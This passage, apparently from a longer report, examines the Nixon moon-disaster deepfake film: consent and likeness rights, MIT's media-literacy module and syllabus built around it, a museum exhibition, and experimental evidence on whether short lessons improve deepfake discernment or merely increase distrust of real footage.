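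In August 2024, Respeecher also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, then a bill in the US Congress, which would let people decide who may use their voice or likeness in a digital replica. According to Khimiak, this right would be a form of property that people could license and pass on to their heirs. It could therefore give a dead politician's family a say in how a replica is used, which Respeecher's principles do not give them.

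The effect on a new Nixon film would depend largely on details the endorsement doesn't discuss, such as whether the right would cover people who died before the law took effect and whether documentaries and works of art would need permission.

Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that 84 percent of respondents wanted individuals to be protected against unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. People might answer differently about a president who died decades ago.

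Buzz Aldrin's consent could matter as well as Nixon's. Aldrin was 89 and alive when the film premiered, and its synthetic Nixon tells the nation that Aldrin is going to die on the moon. Rules about voice cloning would not have given Aldrin a say, because the makers cloned only Nixon's voice.

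## How is the film used in teaching, and does such teaching work?

Teachers can use the film with articles on its website and with a free online module from MIT that uses the film as its main example. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether either one makes people better judges of media. Experiments on similar teaching suggest that a short lesson can help people recognise fakes, at least for a while, but that a warning alone about deepfakes mostly makes them doubt everything.

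### The website's resources

MIT's *Resources* lists ten items to go with the film. An interactive feature shows how the team made it, and the articles include an introduction called "Deepfakes 101", pieces on harmful and beneficial uses of synthetic media, and one on whether technology can detect fakes. Another article, "Moon Conspiracy Theories Debunked", disputes the theories that people accuse the film of encouraging.

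MERLOT, an online library that reviews teaching materials, recommends the site for high schools and general college courses. In its review, MERLOT calls the site compelling but cautions that the resources have no set order, so the lessons don't build on each other and students may get confused.

### The MIT module

Joshua Glick wrote the module, "Media Literacy in the Age of Deepfakes", while teaching film and media at Hendrix College, and D. Fox Harrell oversaw it. According to MIT J-WEL's *Fostering media literacy in the age of deepfakes* (2023), a grant from J-WEL, an MIT education lab, paid for classroom sessions and the online course.

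The first of the module's three parts defines misinformation and related terms. The second has 25 slides on deepfakes. It opens with the question of whether students have heard of a deepfake, followed by the line "Perhaps you have been warned about them." Later slides cover satire, documentary and other uses that serve the public. The third part returns to the film in ten slides, which begin with Apollo 11 as one of the first global media events and end with how the team made the fake.

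MIT's slide *Perils and possibilities of synthetic media-as-mass media*, which introduces the film, wrongly says that Safire prepared his speech "in case of a crash". The directors invented the crash, so a course on misinformation repeats part of the film's fiction as history. A teacher could have students check the slide against Safire's memo, which is public.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Media Literacy in the Age of Deepfakes* (2021) gives five learning goals. Students should be able to:

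- define terms such as "misinformation", "deepfake" and "civic media";
- understand the forms misinformation takes and the harm it does;
- analyse it with methods from several disciplines, and know what digital forensics, verification and policy contribute;
- find and cite primary and secondary sources;
- recognise ways to use synthetic media for the public good.

Only the third goal has much to do with detecting fakes. MIT also counts finding, judging and making media as parts of media literacy.

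MERLOT reviewed the module too, and found it logical and coherent, with useful online checks of understanding. It complained of a broken link and a lot of scrolling, and doubted that the site was fully accessible to disabled users. The review's section on "potential effectiveness" contains the reviewers' judgement of the material, not results from any test of what students learned.

### What students do with the film

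Teachers also get a syllabus, a bibliography and design prompts to adapt. Glick's (2021) syllabus, in *Media Literacy in the Age of Deepfakes*, is for a 14-week college seminar that meets twice a week. After an introductory week on the pandemic, the class studies old hoaxes and the history of American media, then social media, the 2016 election and deepfakes. The second half is about media that serve the public.

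The film takes up all of week 9. Students watch it and read the material on its website, along with a chapter by the space historian Roger Launius on Americans' differing reactions to the moon landings. For the second class they read three pieces from the film's website: the account of how the team made the film, the article on conspiracy theories and the directors' essay defending the project. Glick calls the week "Ethics and Aesthetics of the Archive" but assigns no readings by critics of the film, so a teacher who wants a debate about its ethics will have to add some.

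Students write a five-page paper on a case of misinformation from before 2000 and a seven-page essay on a technology put to public use. They also work in groups of three on a 20-minute presentation about one way to fight misinformation. None of these assignments tests whether they can tell a real video from a fake one.

In one of the design prompts, Glick (2021), in *Synthetic Media for the Civic Good*, has groups of three enter an imaginary Ford Foundation competition. They must pitch an original work of synthetic media in at least 12 slides. The prompt takes them through six steps:

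1. choose a kind of project, such as satire or the re-creation of a historical event;
2. explain why it is needed now and whom it would benefit;
3. sketch the project and the stages of making it;
4. decide where people would come across it, such as a museum, a post office or a website;
5. pick the software;
6. present the idea to the class and to professors playing the foundation's grant officers, who vote for a winner.

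Suppose a group of students proposes a synthetic broadcast in which a long-dead mayor reads a flood warning that the city drafted but never needed. This is close to what Panetta and Burgund did with Nixon. They would have to justify the project, find a place for it and name their tools. But no step explicitly requires them to say how viewers would learn that the broadcast was fake, or whether the mayor's family had agreed to it. Those are the hardest questions about the Nixon film, and a teacher would do well to add them.

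### The documentary and the exhibition

In the 30-minute documentary "To Make a Deepfake", Scientific American showed the Nixon video to experts on AI, digital privacy, law and human rights, and recorded their reactions. A class that has just seen the Nixon video can compare its reactions with theirs.

Glick also co-curated "Deepfake: Unstable Evidence on Screen", the exhibition that the Museum of the Moving Image in New York built around the film. The exhibition placed the fake Nixon in a long history of deceptive footage. Popular Science's *Deepfakes may use new technology, but they’re based on an old idea* describes how, in the 1890s, the Edison Manufacturing Company mixed staged battles with real footage of the Spanish-American War and didn't tell audiences which was which. Glick's co-curator, Barbara Miller, didn't want visitors to think that AI was the source of all distrust in media.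 The museum also showed clips from "Welcome to Chechnya", a documentary that used deepfake technology to hide the faces of persecuted LGBTQ activists.

The installation has also been to several festivals. The MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality lists selections in Copenhagen and Bristol, and Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, has featured the project.

### Can a short lesson help people recognise fakes?

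The most useful recent evidence comes from *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,200 Americans online and randomly assigned them to six groups. One group got no lesson. Each of the others got a different one: written tips on common errors in AI-generated images, the same tips with example pictures, a game of finding the errors, ten rounds of practice with feedback, or a paragraph on how AI generates images. Everyone then judged ten fake images and five real ones. The researchers kept the answers of 1,112 people, 764 of whom returned two weeks later to judge a new set of images.

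| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | Fakes recognised two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| How AI generates images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

Only the two sets of tips made a statistically significant difference to how many fakes people caught, and after two weeks neither difference was still significant. However, both groups that had read tips were still ahead by about five points, and so many participants had dropped out that the study could easily have missed a small lasting benefit.

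The last lesson in the table is the most like the film's teaching, since the website and the module both explain at length how the team made the fake Nixon. On its own, this explanation didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. It did make them less willing to share fakes, as did the game and the illustrated tips, but this effect had also disappeared two weeks later. The lesson was only a paragraph long, so it is a poor test of a 14-week seminar, and the experiment used still images rather than video.

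There is some evidence that teaching people about fake video and speech works. A researcher writes in The Conway Daily Sun that, in a study with colleagues, both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting AI-generated video and audio of politicians.

### Better discernment or more suspicion?

Discernment is the ability to tell real items from fake ones. Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything will catch more fakes but also reject more real items. In the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, a person who called every image fake would have got 10 of the 15 right, while participants who had no lesson averaged about 10.3.

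A simple way to separate the two is to subtract the share of real images that people wrongly call fake from the share of fakes they catch. Without a lesson, the difference is 61.3 minus 16.0, or about 45 points. With the illustrated tips, it is 74.3 minus 20.0, or about 54. The tips therefore improved discernment by about 9 points, which is less than the 13-point rise in the share of fakes caught.

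Geissler and colleagues' results are too uncertain to support their conclusion that the lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images. For the illustrated tips, the data fit anything from a rise of about one point in recognising real images to a fall of about nine, and their own test of whether the difference was negligible was inconclusive. They also mention earlier studies in which tips on deepfake images made people worse at recognising real ones.

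A warning about deepfakes can have worse results when it comes without instruction. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested the effect of reading such a warning just before watching a political video. The warning said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people "appear to say things they've never said".

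In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points among people who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 among those who saw the real recording. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the warning made people more suspicious of the video they saw but didn't help them tell real from fake.

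The second experiment used only a real video, from 2002, in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, 24 percent of those who had seen no warning thought the video was a deepfake, compared with 35 percent of those who had seen one. The warning also reduced the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

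The film's makers identify a particular video as fake and show how they made it, whereas this warning cast doubt on whatever came next. Ternovski and colleagues caution that other ways of informing people may not have the same effect, and they didn't test how long the distrust lasts. But a clip of the film with a caption about how dangerous deepfakes have become would be much closer to their warning than to Glick's seminar.

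Panetta and Burgund's measure of success, whether viewers later look more critically at videos online, doesn't distinguish careful checking from blanket distrust. Someone who checks where a video came from would meet that standard, and so would someone who dismisses genuine footage of a crime. By the same standard, the warning about Romney was a success. Panetta told Popular Science that the aim wasn't to frighten people into disbelieving everything, which would be as big a problem as misinformation. Finding out whether the film avoids that effect would require testing viewers on real videos as well as fake ones.

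Another possible side effect is overconfidence, but the evidence for it is thin. In the study by Geissler and colleagues, people who practised with feedback rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, compared with 68 for those with no lesson, but caught slightly fewer fakes. Neither difference was statistically significant. Across the study, confident people did only a little better than unconfident ones.

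Fake videos may also still affect people who know they are fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fabricated videos of politicians but didn't repair the emotional damage. Most of that damage faded within a week. This complicates any lesson that lets a fake affect people emotionally before explaining it. It matters less for the Nixon film, which gives viewers no reason to think badly of anyone.

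### What still helps when fakes improve

Lessons about visible errors go out of date. The tips in the 2025 experiment were to look for merged fingers and impossible reflections, but this advice is useless once image generators stop making those mistakes. The flaws in the Nixon film are an even worse guide, because a genuine broadcast of the period could sound just as hollow. A student who learned to listen for those flaws could easily accept a better fake and reject a real recording.

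The film's crash scene is a better lesson because it is re-edited NASA footage, with no AI errors to find. Viewers can catch the trick only if they know the original footage or the history, or look them up. Burgund told Popular Science that these old methods still work, and even a wrong caption on an unaltered photograph can mislead people.

Most of the MIT module doesn't depend on the state of deepfake technology. Its readings on deepfakes date from 2017 to 2020 and need replacing, but a student who has traced how a hoax from before 2000 spread and which people profited from it can ask the same questions about a new hoax. Popular Science suggests that anyone scrolling through the news ask similar questions, such as who is spreading an item and whether that source is trustworthy.

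This approach has its own weakness, because people often judge a source by its politics. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied 106 popular comments on a post containing an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief. About 82 percent expressed distrust of the post, but only 10 percent of the reasons given concerned AI, while 37 percent concerned the person who had posted it. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say. Comments are an imperfect guide to what people believe, as Mohamed acknowledges, but those who distrusted the post seem to have been right largely by luck. A class would have to practise checking sources that students like as well as those they already distrust.

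It isn't clear how many students get any such teaching. Gerstl-Pepin (2026) writes in *Generative AI, Deepfakes, & Disinformation* that many US states have no law supporting media literacy education. In the states that do, it is uncertain how much schools teach it and whether they cover generative AI. Earlier research found that the policies lacked funding and training. MIT's module is free, which helps with the lack of funding, but teachers still need the time and knowledge to use it well.
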